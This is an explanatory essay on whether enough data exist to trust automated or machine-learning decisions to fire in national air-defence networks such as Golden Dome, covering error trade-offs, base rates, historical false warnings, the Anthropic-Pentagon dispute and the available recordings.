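# Autonomous air-defence networks: whether the data exist to trust a machine's decision to fire

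## What an automated air-defence network does, and the question about its data

An air-defence network links radars, satellites and other sensors to missiles, guns or lasers that can destroy objects in flight. Computers combine the sensor readings, estimate what each object is and where it is going, and propose or choose a weapon to stop it. The best-known example is Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011, mainly against short-range rockets. Several governments now want networks that cover whole countries and deal with a wider range of threats, from small drones to intercontinental ballistic missiles. The largest of these plans is Golden Dome, in the United States. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* described it as far bigger and more sophisticated than the systems now protecting Israel or South Korea.

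In a large attack, such a network may face hundreds of objects within minutes, too many for people to assess one by one. Military planners therefore want software to take over more of the work, possibly including the decision to fire. Some of that software would use machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Experts disagree about whether anyone has enough of the right examples.

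### From sensor reading to launch

Suppose a coastal radar detects an object flying low over the sea toward a city. It could be a cruise missile, a private aeroplane or a friendly military drone returning to base.

The first step is detection. The radar receives echoes from the object mixed with reflections from waves, birds and weather, and software registers a detection when an echo exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter objects but produces more false alarms.

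A single echo gives a rough position at one moment, so software next works out which echoes come from the same object and joins them into a track, the network's running estimate of that object's position, speed and identity. The software usually predicts the object's next position, then corrects the prediction using the new measurement. If the object was 10 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second, the software predicts 9.5 kilometres two seconds later. If the radar then measures 9.6 kilometres, the new estimate falls between the two figures, nearer to the one with the smaller expected error. With several sensors, the software must also decide whether two radars have detected one object or two.

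Classification assigns the track to a type, such as ballistic missile, drone, aircraft or bird, using its speed, height, manoeuvres and the strength of its echo. Identification is the separate task of working out whose it is. The network can send a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, and it can compare the track with flight plans and civil transponder signals. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break, crews switch them off and some drones carry none.

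Threat assessment then estimates where the object will arrive, how soon, and what is there. The next step is choosing a weapon, which depends on which interceptors can reach the object in time, how likely each is to hit, and how many will remain for later attackers. This is fairly simple for one object but becomes a hard optimisation problem for hundreds, because an interceptor assigned to one is unavailable for the others.

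Finally, a person or a rule authorises the shot, the interceptor launches, and the sensors look for signs that the object has broken up. If it has not and there is time, the network may fire again.

The engagement decision is the choice to fire at a track, hold fire or leave it to another weapon. Any mistake in the earlier steps carries over into this decision. An officer who approves a shot usually sees a labelled symbol, which several processing steps have produced from the radar echoes.

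Networks also fail at this point when the sensors work. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis, in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. The outpost launched no interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

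### Written rules and learned models

Machines have run large parts of this chain for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles, can search, track, fire and check the result by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for larger warships, lets a crew set conditions in advance, such as a track's speed, height and direction, and in one mode it fires at tracks that meet them. Patriot, a US Army missile system, classifies tracks by their flight behaviour and has an automatic mode and one in which an operator approves each shot. Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and does not intercept it if it will hit open ground.

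These functions rely mainly on fixed rules and the physics of flight. Because the rules are written down, an engineer with access can trace why the system marked a track as a missile and change the value responsible. A rule may still be bad, or a case may arise that its author never imagined.

Developers of a machine-learning model instead collect many sensor readings together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. How the model will treat a new track depends heavily on the examples it learned from, so the supply of data matters much more than it did for Phalanx.

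The Pentagon has not published a list of the tasks that Golden Dome would give to such models, so the available accounts come mostly from analysts and contractors. In Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, Vincent Carchidi and Carter Palmer write that a model would at minimum have to recognise a missile launch from satellite infrared data. It might also determine the type of missile and put the information into a form that crews can use. They say this would require, among other things, a connection to the rest of the system, an identification within a few minutes, and a confidence rating with back-ups. Time is short because one aim is to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning, which leaves about three minutes for both the decision and the interception. They think other techniques are probably better for calculating trajectories.

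Rob Mitrevski, who heads Golden Dome strategy at the defence company L3Harris, expects AI to play a role further along the chain, matching threats to interceptors and putting the shots in order, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). At the same event, Patrick Biltgen of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said that AI models can now translate between the data standards of old and new systems. ExecutiveGov reported that the US Army has talked with the weapons company Anduril about adding more AI to the fire-control functions of its main air-defence command system. In these accounts, machine learning would mostly be used for classification, choosing weapons and combining data from different sources, while conventional methods would still predict flight paths. The least settled question is who or what would authorise the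 shot.

### Two kinds of error, and three places for a person

An engagement decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful engagement means firing at something that should have been left alone, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A missed threat is a hostile object that the network fails to recognise or engage in time, as at Tower 22. If a commander demands stronger evidence before firing, wrongful engagements become rarer but missed threats become more common, and relaxing the demand has the opposite effect. Reducing both at once takes better information or more time. A claim that a system "stops 99% of threats" is therefore of little use without knowing how often the system fires at the wrong thing.

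Military writers describe the human role by where a person stands in relation to a "loop" that runs from sensing to firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine starts engagements and a person watches and can stop them. With a human out of the loop, the machine engages and nobody can intervene. The same equipment can operate in more than one of these ways. A Patriot crew, for example, can change modes. A supervisor who has a few seconds to review dozens of tracks is formally on the loop but may be unable to stop anything.

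Biltgen thinks the need for speed will make more automation unavoidable. "The human is the weak point in the loop," he said at the SpaceNews event, adding that "full auto mode" may be necessary in some scenarios, provided the system first undergoes proper verification and validation. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because someone has to specify what data would satisfy it.

### Golden Dome in December 2026

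President Donald Trump ordered the project in January 2025 under the name "The Iron Dome for America". According to a summary by Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, the order responds to ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and "other advanced aerial attacks". (Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.) In the panel discussion *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS missile-defence specialist Tom Karako stressed that the project is an initiative and not a single system. Its first job is to make existing equipment work together. Defense One (2025) drew the same conclusion from the Pentagon's briefings to industry, which centred on connecting radars, sensors and missiles already in use or in development. These include Patriot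 and the 44 US interceptors in Alaska and California meant to stop long-range missiles.

General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge, explained in September 2026 that the plan has two stages. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first is due by 2028 and would use existing capabilities against a surprise strike on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. The executive order suggested a broader start, since it also mentioned attacks by "peer" adversaries, in practice Russia and China.

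Meanwhile, the sensor layer is growing. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Golden Dome for America*. Orbital interceptors are further from deployment. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027, but Guetlein has told Congress that he will not produce the interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

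Cost estimates differ by a factor of more than six, partly because they describe different things. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, puts the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not released its design, so CBO priced a notional system that would fulfil the executive order. Interceptors in orbit make up about 60 percent of the total. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* helps explain that share, reporting that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to destroy ten intercontinental missiles during their boost phase. CBO found that a full-scale attack by a peer or near-peer adversary could still overwhelm the system. Guetlein says outside estimates misjudge what he is building, but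 the Pentagon has turned down CBO's requests for briefings. The same secrecy makes it hard to establish which sensors will supply data to the software and what recordings its developers hold.

The command-and-control layer matters most here because it contains the software between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon wants to automate it, according to remarks by Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). General Gregory Guillot, who leads the military command responsible for defending North America, said that combining "probably a dozen or more" separate command systems on one screen was perhaps the biggest challenge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* (March 2026) reported his comment and described the nine companies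 building the layer. Each has its own contract, but the group divides the work among its members and can vote to expel a company that falls behind. The government acts as lead integrator and owns the technical baseline. In Potomac Officers Club's *All About the DOW's Unexpected, Novel Consortium Model for Golden Dome C2*, a Pentagon spokesperson named eight of the companies: Aalyria, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Palantir, Raytheon, Scale and Swoop.

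Holmes said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but few details are available. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the first large tests were used to validate software and the links from sensor to shooter.

The programme's funding is less certain than its schedule. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure that may not produce a law. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported on 19 November that Senate appropriators had instead proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and wanted an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment. Holmes said earlier money was keeping the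 work going, and the Pentagon still aims for a first operational capability in the summer of 2028. Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

Other countries have announced similar plans, though none on this scale. Turkey began its Steel Dome in 2024, and India's Sudarshan Chakra and Taiwan's T-Dome followed in 2025. In November 2025 the Italian defence company Leonardo presented its Michelangelo Dome, which it offers to European governments as a way to connect sensors and weapons from different makers.

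### Automation that rises with the threat

On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that people could approve every engagement in peacetime, and that the system could shift gradually toward "more and more automation" as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who report the remarks, support the programme and accept his reasoning up to a point, because no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time that a hypersonic attack allows. They object that he has not said who would control the shift. Someone must determine that the threat has accelerated and decide which engagements the system may then undertake alone. An adversary might also learn what triggers the shift.

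The arrangement would also produce little evidence about the automated setting before it was needed. In peacetime people would approve every shot, and there would be very few real shots to approve. The automated setting would be used mainly during a large attack, the situation with which there is least experience. Good performance in peacetime with human approval would not establish that the automated setting would perform well in a large attack.

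Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as a model, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds with no person in the chain. They argue that this works because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful but limited. Firing an interceptor needlessly can bring down an aircraft, which is far more serious than sending people to a shelter for a few minutes. A network against intercontinental missiles also lacks thousands of real launches to rehearse against.

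Their complaint that the government "has not yet bought the decision" seems too strong, since nine companies hold contracts for the command layer, but the public record contains no rule for when the software may fire. Daniel Karbler, a retired general who led the Army's space and missile defence command, told the CSIS panel that he would push authority to fire down "to the lowest level possible" because some threats appear with little warning. He was talking about people, and an officer's training and record give grounds for confidence. Giving software the same authority requires other grounds.

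### Do the data exist?

Carchidi and Palmer doubt that there are grounds for trusting a machine's decision to fire. A model that identifies missiles needs relevant examples to learn from, and such data, if they exist, are largely classified. They write that it is "not at all clear" whether the right kinds and amounts of data exist, classified or not. They add that machine learning works best where mistakes are tolerable and the domain is "closed", meaning that the available information is all the task requires. Intercepting a missile in its boost phase meets neither condition. They would therefore use AI only as a set of modules within a larger system that does not depend on the modules' outputs alone.

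Dan Knight, vice president of sensors and data integration at the defence contractor Arcfield, sounded far more confident at the SpaceNews event in August 2025. He said that many of the necessary data streams already exist, but that the data are "just not in the right places". He proposed using systems engineering to map the existing infrastructure and building from there.

Neither claim came with an inventory of the existing data. Carchidi and Palmer work from public information, so their doubt does not show that the data are missing. Knight works in data integration and has a professional interest in a diagnosis that calls for more of it. But Karbler told the CSIS panel that frequent missile attacks over the past decade have made US warning crews well practised at detecting and tracking launches. Those launches were presumably recorded, which gives Knight's claim some support.

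The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because "data" covers three different needs. Data for operation are the live readings the network uses during an attack. They must arrive within seconds, in a common format and with accurate timestamps. If two radars' clocks differ by one second, a missile travelling at two kilometres per second will appear in two places two kilometres apart, and the network may count it as two missiles. Knight's remark about streams in the wrong places fits this need well, and engineering can do much to meet it.

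Training data are past sensor readings with labels, and the labels require ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what each object was. A radar near an airport may supply an excellent live feed for years and record many airliners but no cruise missiles. Other sensors may have recorded objects that nobody ever identified. Such feeds could be complete for operational use but of little use for training a model on the cases that matter, so Knight could be right about the live streams while Carchidi and Palmer are right about the training examples.

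Neither side addressed the need for developers to keep test data separate from training data. A model's score on examples it has already learned from is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Each recording used for training therefore cannot be used for testing, which is a problem if recordings of real attacks are scarce. A recording is also not enough to test an engagement decision, because it shows only what the sensors picked up after the shots that crews took, not what they would have picked up after different ones.

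## How reliable a decision to fire must be

How much data developers need depends on how often the software may be wrong. Software that may err once in a hundred shots needs far less testing than software that may err only once in a million. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on how many harmless objects are in the sky for every hostile one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

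Suppose the network estimates that a track is a threat with probability p. Let Cw be the cost of a wrongful engagement and Cm the cost of a missed threat, both measured on one scale, such as expected deaths. Firing does harm if the track is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire does harm if the track is hostile, so the expected cost of holding is p × Cm. Firing is the better choice when

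(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99% if a wrongful engagement would be 99 times as bad as a miss. The higher threshold might apply when a track seems to be a cheap drone heading for an empty shed but could be a small passenger plane.

The threshold is much lower for a nuclear warhead. If the warhead would kill 100,000 people and the track might instead be an airliner carrying 200, the threshold is about 0.2%. A planner who accepts those numbers should fire at a track that has one chance in 500 of being the warhead. An error of half a percentage point in the estimate of p rarely matters when the threshold is 50%, but here it could lead the system to shoot down an airliner.

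The simple rule also assumes that interceptors never miss and never run out. Let k be the chance that a shot destroys a real threat, and c the harm from having one interceptor fewer for later attackers. The threshold becomes (Cw + c) / (Cw + k × Cm). If Cw and Cm are equal, a shot has a 50% chance of a hit and interceptors are plentiful, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. It rises further as the stock runs down. Waiting a few seconds for another radar reading may improve the estimate of p, but it can also lower k, because the interceptor has less time to reach its target.

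A miss does less harm if another weapon can fire later. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* reported that leaked presentations from an industry conference describe four layers of interceptors. Other things being equal, designers could therefore require stronger evidence before the outer layers fire than before the last one does.

Someone in authority has to choose Cw and Cm, because they cannot be derived from sensor data. The choice is partly moral and political. The Pentagon has not published values of either for Golden Dome.

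### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

Suppose a network follows 100,000 tracks, ten of them hostile, and its classifier raises an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are real, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all tracks correctly.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with how common something was to begin with. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of tracks that are hostile. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then the probability that an alarm is real is

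d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

In the example, b is 0.0001, so most alarms come from harmless tracks. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the 9% share of alarms that are real. For 99% of alarms to be real, the classifier could raise only one false alarm for every 99 true ones. With ten hostile objects, that means about 0.1 false alarms among 99,990 harmless tracks, or about one in a million.

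Even one false alarm per million flights may be too many for a whole country. US air traffic controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year, so that rate would produce about 16 false alarms a year, even if nobody attacked. Software that fired on every alarm would need a much lower rate, and testing for such a rate directly would take millions of trials.

A mass attack changes the picture completely. The table applies the same classifier, with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms, to three invented situations.

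| Situation | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 10 | 99,990 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Raid through busy airspace | 50 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 5 | 91% |
| Mass attack, few other aircraft | 800 | 200 | 792 | 0.2 | more than 99.9% |

In the mass attack, false alarms are almost no problem. Missed targets matter more, because the classifier misses eight of the 800 hostile objects. The raid through busy airspace is the most awkward case, because a commander might be satisfied with 91% of the alarms being real, even though the system would fire on five harmless aircraft on average.

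Clearing the sky beforehand would help, but an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. On 11 September 2001, US controllers needed more than two hours to land some 4,500 aircraft.

The base rate also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose developers train the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and 99.9% of its alarms on those tracks are real. If nobody adjusts the score for the real mix of traffic, the software may display 99.9% confidence in the quiet period, when the correct figure is 9%. Adjusting it requires an estimate of how many hostile objects are present, which is hardest to make at the start of a surprise attack.

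The cost threshold and Bayes' rule can be combined into one condition. Firing on an alarm makes sense when

d / f > (Cw / Cm) × (harmless tracks / hostile tracks).

The left-hand side measures how well the classifier separates the two groups, and it is 990 in these examples. In the quiet period there are 9,999 harmless tracks for each hostile one, so if both mistakes are equally bad, 990 is too low by a factor of about ten.

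A second check can make up the difference, but only if the two checks fail independently. If the second is 100 times as likely to flag a hostile object as a harmless one, it raises the share of quiet-period alarms that are real from 9% to about 91%.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile-warning systems are the extreme case of a low base rate. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false.

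On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating such an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

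On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts again showed missiles approaching, this time in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers grew suspicious because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The sensors had again detected nothing. A failed computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment was putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in messages that reported how many missiles had been detected. The fault returned three days later.

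The third warning came from the Soviet side on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars found nothing. The satellite sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

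Petrov's reasoning roughly matched Bayes' rule. He already believed that an attack of that kind was very unlikely, and a single alarm from an unproven system was not enough to change his mind. But his view of how a war would begin was partly a guess, and a real attack might have looked different.

The arithmetic does not account for what happened in the two American cases. The sensors were working, but errors arose in the computers and communications equipment behind them, so a perfect classifier of radar echoes would not have prevented either alarm. In each case a single fault produced false tracks for a whole attack, whereas a rate of "one in a million tracks" might suggest that false tracks appear one at a time.

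This matters for General Guetlein's idea of increasing automation as a threat accelerates. A lower firing threshold makes sense in a mass attack because most tracks are then hostile. But in 1979 the computers showed a mass attack that did not exist. If such a display had switched a network to its automated setting, the software would have assumed that most tracks were hostile when they were ordinary flights. The signal that changes the setting therefore needs a check that is independent of the firing software.

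People caught all three errors, but that does not prove people are reliable, because other crews have shot down airliners by mistake. The officers in 1979 and 1980 also had minutes to consult other sources, but a network facing hypersonic missiles may have much less time.

### Whether there is time for a person

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said the timelines allow only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", with no person in or on the loop. She was speaking at an online discussion on 27 August 2025, published as the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025).

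Porter's best-known figure is for a single interceptor chasing a hypersonic glider, a weapon that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. While the interceptor is in flight, it receives updates on the target's position. It then has to find the target with its own sensor, less than about seven seconds after the last update by Porter's estimate.

However, those seconds come after launch. They are a good reason to automate guidance, but they do not rule out having a person approve the launch.

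Porter's other reasons are stronger. A major adversary would send many missiles at once, from many directions, and the network would have to match them with many interceptors. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 300 tracks would need 50 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Porter also expects the enemy to jam communications, so parts of the network would have to keep working while cut off from the rest. She concludes that no command centre would have the complete picture a person would need to supervise the network.

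The time available to decide depends on the weapon and the stage of its flight. Michael Griffin, a former under secretary for research and engineering who spoke at the same event, said that defenders have 10 or 20 minutes while a long-range missile coasts through space. An officer could use some of that time to confirm that an attack is real, then let software assign hundreds of interceptors. A person would still make the decision that the false warnings of 1979 to 1983 put at risk. The boost phase is too short for this approach.

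Porter herself expects noisy and probably falsified sensor data, and asked how anyone could trust the combined result. She also said there is little training data for telling warheads from decoys in space. She considers these engineering problems that the country's best people could solve, since no law of physics prevents it. But a shortage of time shows only that a person could not do the job. A government could conclude from the same facts that it should not attempt some interceptions until it has better evidence.

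Others at the time saw a more limited role for the machine. Wald, an expert at Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One that AI could recommend interceptions while people moved from in the loop to on the loop. He thought this could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". *Space Innovation & Defense* (2025), a paper on Golden Dome from the technology forum ATARC, described AI as a decision-support tool that was "not yet mature enough for autonomous lethal decisions".

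Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants to go further than Wald and have a system identify a threat and select the weapon by itself, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. His goal includes accuracy, but the article gives no figure for how accurate the system must be.

### Missile defence in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

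The argument about speed became a public dispute in early 2026. Emil Michael, who now holds Griffin's old post and runs the Pentagon's AI work, had been renegotiating contracts with AI companies, including Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

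Anthropic's chief executive explained the weapons restriction on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

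Michael gave his side on a podcast in March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might be unable to tell what to shoot at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk "because it's in space" and the target is "something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

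The two sides disagree about what Anthropic said when Michael raised missile defence. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from people familiar with the administration's view, that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael gave a similar account to Pirate Wires (2026), saying Anthropic offered an exception but wanted a call each time. He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every draft of its contract language would have allowed missile defence.

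Accounts of the exchange differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* described an intercontinental missile instead of a hypersonic one and placed the meeting in January. In a sworn declaration, Michael dated it to 4 December 2025 and repeated that the Pentagon would have had to call in real time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes that declaration and finds no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions, but it does not establish exactly what people said at the meeting.

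Despite the public row, Anthropic was willing in both accounts to make an exception for missile defence. The accounts differ on whether the exception would have applied automatically or only after a call, which would be useless with 90 seconds left. Michael complained more broadly that he could not list every exception the military might need over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable objection to a contract, but it doesn't affect how often the software would be wrong.

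The Pentagon's position is not entirely clear either. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. A week or so later, Michael defended a laser that fires by itself. The two statements are compatible only if "human involvement" includes setting the rules in advance and switching the weapon on.

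The dispute went to court after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March and ordered its products out of military systems. A court in California set aside one designation on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the exclusion was based on "refusal to assent to a contract term".

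On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the second designation stands. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to fire a weapon.

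### Language models and purpose-built classifiers

In much of the public argument, people treat "AI" as one technology. The California court describes Claude as a general-purpose language model, trained on huge datasets to find patterns in language. It can also carry out tasks by itself if given access to tools. It accepts almost any input and can produce a vast range of outputs, and a small change in wording may change its answer. Testers can therefore check only a sample of that range.

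A purpose-built classifier does much less. It might take a track's speed, height and infrared brightness and return a probability for each of five types of object. Engineers can at least estimate d and f by running it on recorded tracks and counting the mistakes, but they need suitable recordings, and the classifier may fail on objects unlike those in its training data.

Amodei's statement is therefore weak evidence about an infrared missile classifier, which Anthropic does not make. Likewise, Phalanx's decades of service are little help in deciding whether a language model should control a weapon. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might judge whether an object is a decoy and which weapon suits its trajectory. Purpose-built software seems better suited than a language model to these narrow, numerical tasks. A language model could be more useful in work further from the decision to fire, such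 as translating between data formats.

Amodei was also writing about the models of February 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Greater general ability may well reduce mistakes, but we cannot infer from it how often a model would fire at the wrong object. Neither side in the dispute has backed its position with a published error rate for decisions to fire.

### From space to crowded airspace

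Michael's claim that interception in space carries little risk assumes that there are few bystanders and that the target is attacking. Whether the target is attacking is the question the software has to answer, so the claim can't take it for granted. The assumption about bystanders is more plausible, but it depends on where the interception takes place.

The case for a very low firing threshold is strongest for warheads coasting through space during a real attack. Griffin said that each warhead would travel in a cloud of decoys and debris, and that interceptors should go after anything in the cloud. Hitting a decoy wastes an interceptor but kills nobody, while a missed warhead could destroy a city. Porter pointed out that the waste still matters, because defenders cannot use up all their interceptors on decoys. Griffin was not worried about debris from the collisions, since a nuclear war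 would be a much greater concern, but that reasoning would not justify debris created by firing on a false alarm.

The argument is much weaker in the boost phase. Countries and companies launch more than 250 rockets into orbit each year, some with crews aboard, and nobody has yet launched a nuclear missile at another country. The base rate of nuclear attacks among launches is therefore close to zero, and shooting down a Russian or Chinese space rocket could start a war. Launch notices and known launch sites would help identify most of these rockets, but the software would have very little time to use them.

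The interception in Michael's example may not take place in space. Griffin thinks a space-based interceptor would probably fail against a hypersonic glider. On a shallow path it would take about half an hour to arrive, and on a steep one it would be very hot and unable to see its target for part of the descent. He would fire from land or sea and hit the glider at an altitude of 30 to 60 kilometres. That is well above airliners, and almost nothing civilian flies so fast at that height. Michael's conclusion could therefore be right for gliders, though for a different reason from his.

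A decision to fire is harder to get right closer to the ground. The classifier separates hostile from harmless objects less well there, because a cruise missile can fly at about the speed of an airliner and a small attack drone can resemble a hobby drone or a large bird. There are also more harmless objects, and some of them carry people.

If one in every 1,000 objects near the base is an attack drone, and firing at a harmless object is as bad as missing a drone, the classifier for Michael's laser must be about 1,000 times as likely to raise an alarm for an attack drone as for anything else. If the harmless objects include helicopters with ten people aboard, and a missed drone would kill one soldier on average, hitting a helicopter is ten times as bad as missing a drone, and the required ratio for helicopters rises to about 10,000. With 99% detection, the laser could mistakenly fire at no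 more than about one in 10,000 helicopters. Soldiers asleep in a barracks would make a miss worse and lower the requirement, but a nearby airport would raise it again.

Phalanx avoids much of this difficulty because it operates on warships, which have few harmless objects near them on the open sea. Defense One notes that firing at something racing toward a ship there is unlikely to hurt bystanders, though it could. The same gun beside a city would face a different mix of tracks, so its record at sea would not show whether it was safe there.

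The required reliability also depends on the weapon. The Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a vehicle-mounted system that can jam a drone, launch a Stinger missile at it or fire a 30 mm cannon. Jamming a harmless drone is usually much less serious than shooting at a small aircraft, so a commander could let the software jam on weaker evidence than it would need to fire the cannon.

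## What data exist and what they leave out

Recent wars have produced more recordings of air attacks than any test programme could. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the US Army's air and missile defence, said in 2026 that its Middle East units had spent 14 months in "the largest air and missile defense fight in U.S. history", according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones*. But software that decides whether to fire also needs recordings that cover the right objects, have reliable labels and include many things that nobody should shoot at. Wars produce such recordings less readily.

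### The recordings and who holds them

Governments publish counts of what they shot down but rarely release the recordings, so outsiders have to infer what the recordings contain from which sensors took part. The largest recent count for the Middle East comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces there. He testified, according to TWZ, that the United States, Israel and their Arab partners intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel.

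Iran's first attack on Israel, in April 2024, was smaller, with about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, according to *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) from FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank. In Ukraine, Russian launches have routinely reached 700 missiles and drones a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

The table places these wars beside the other main sources of real data.

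| Source | Approximate number | What the sensors recorded | Who holds the recordings | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intercept flight tests | More than 100 since 2001, about 20 of them against long-range missiles | Radar and infrared readings, plus signals from the target and interceptor | Missile Defense Agency and the armed services | Almost complete |
| Satellite observation of foreign launches | Probably thousands since 1970; no public total | Heat from the engines during powered flight | US Space Force and intelligence agencies | Good for announced launches, partly inferred for others |
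| Iron Dome | Thousands of interceptions since 2011 | Radar tracks of rockets and interceptors | Israel's armed forces and the manufacturer, Rafael | Good for rocket type and landing point |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Tens of thousands of drones and several thousand missiles | Radar tracks, sound, ordinary and thermal video | Ukraine, with some sharing | Good where crews find wreckage, patchy elsewhere |
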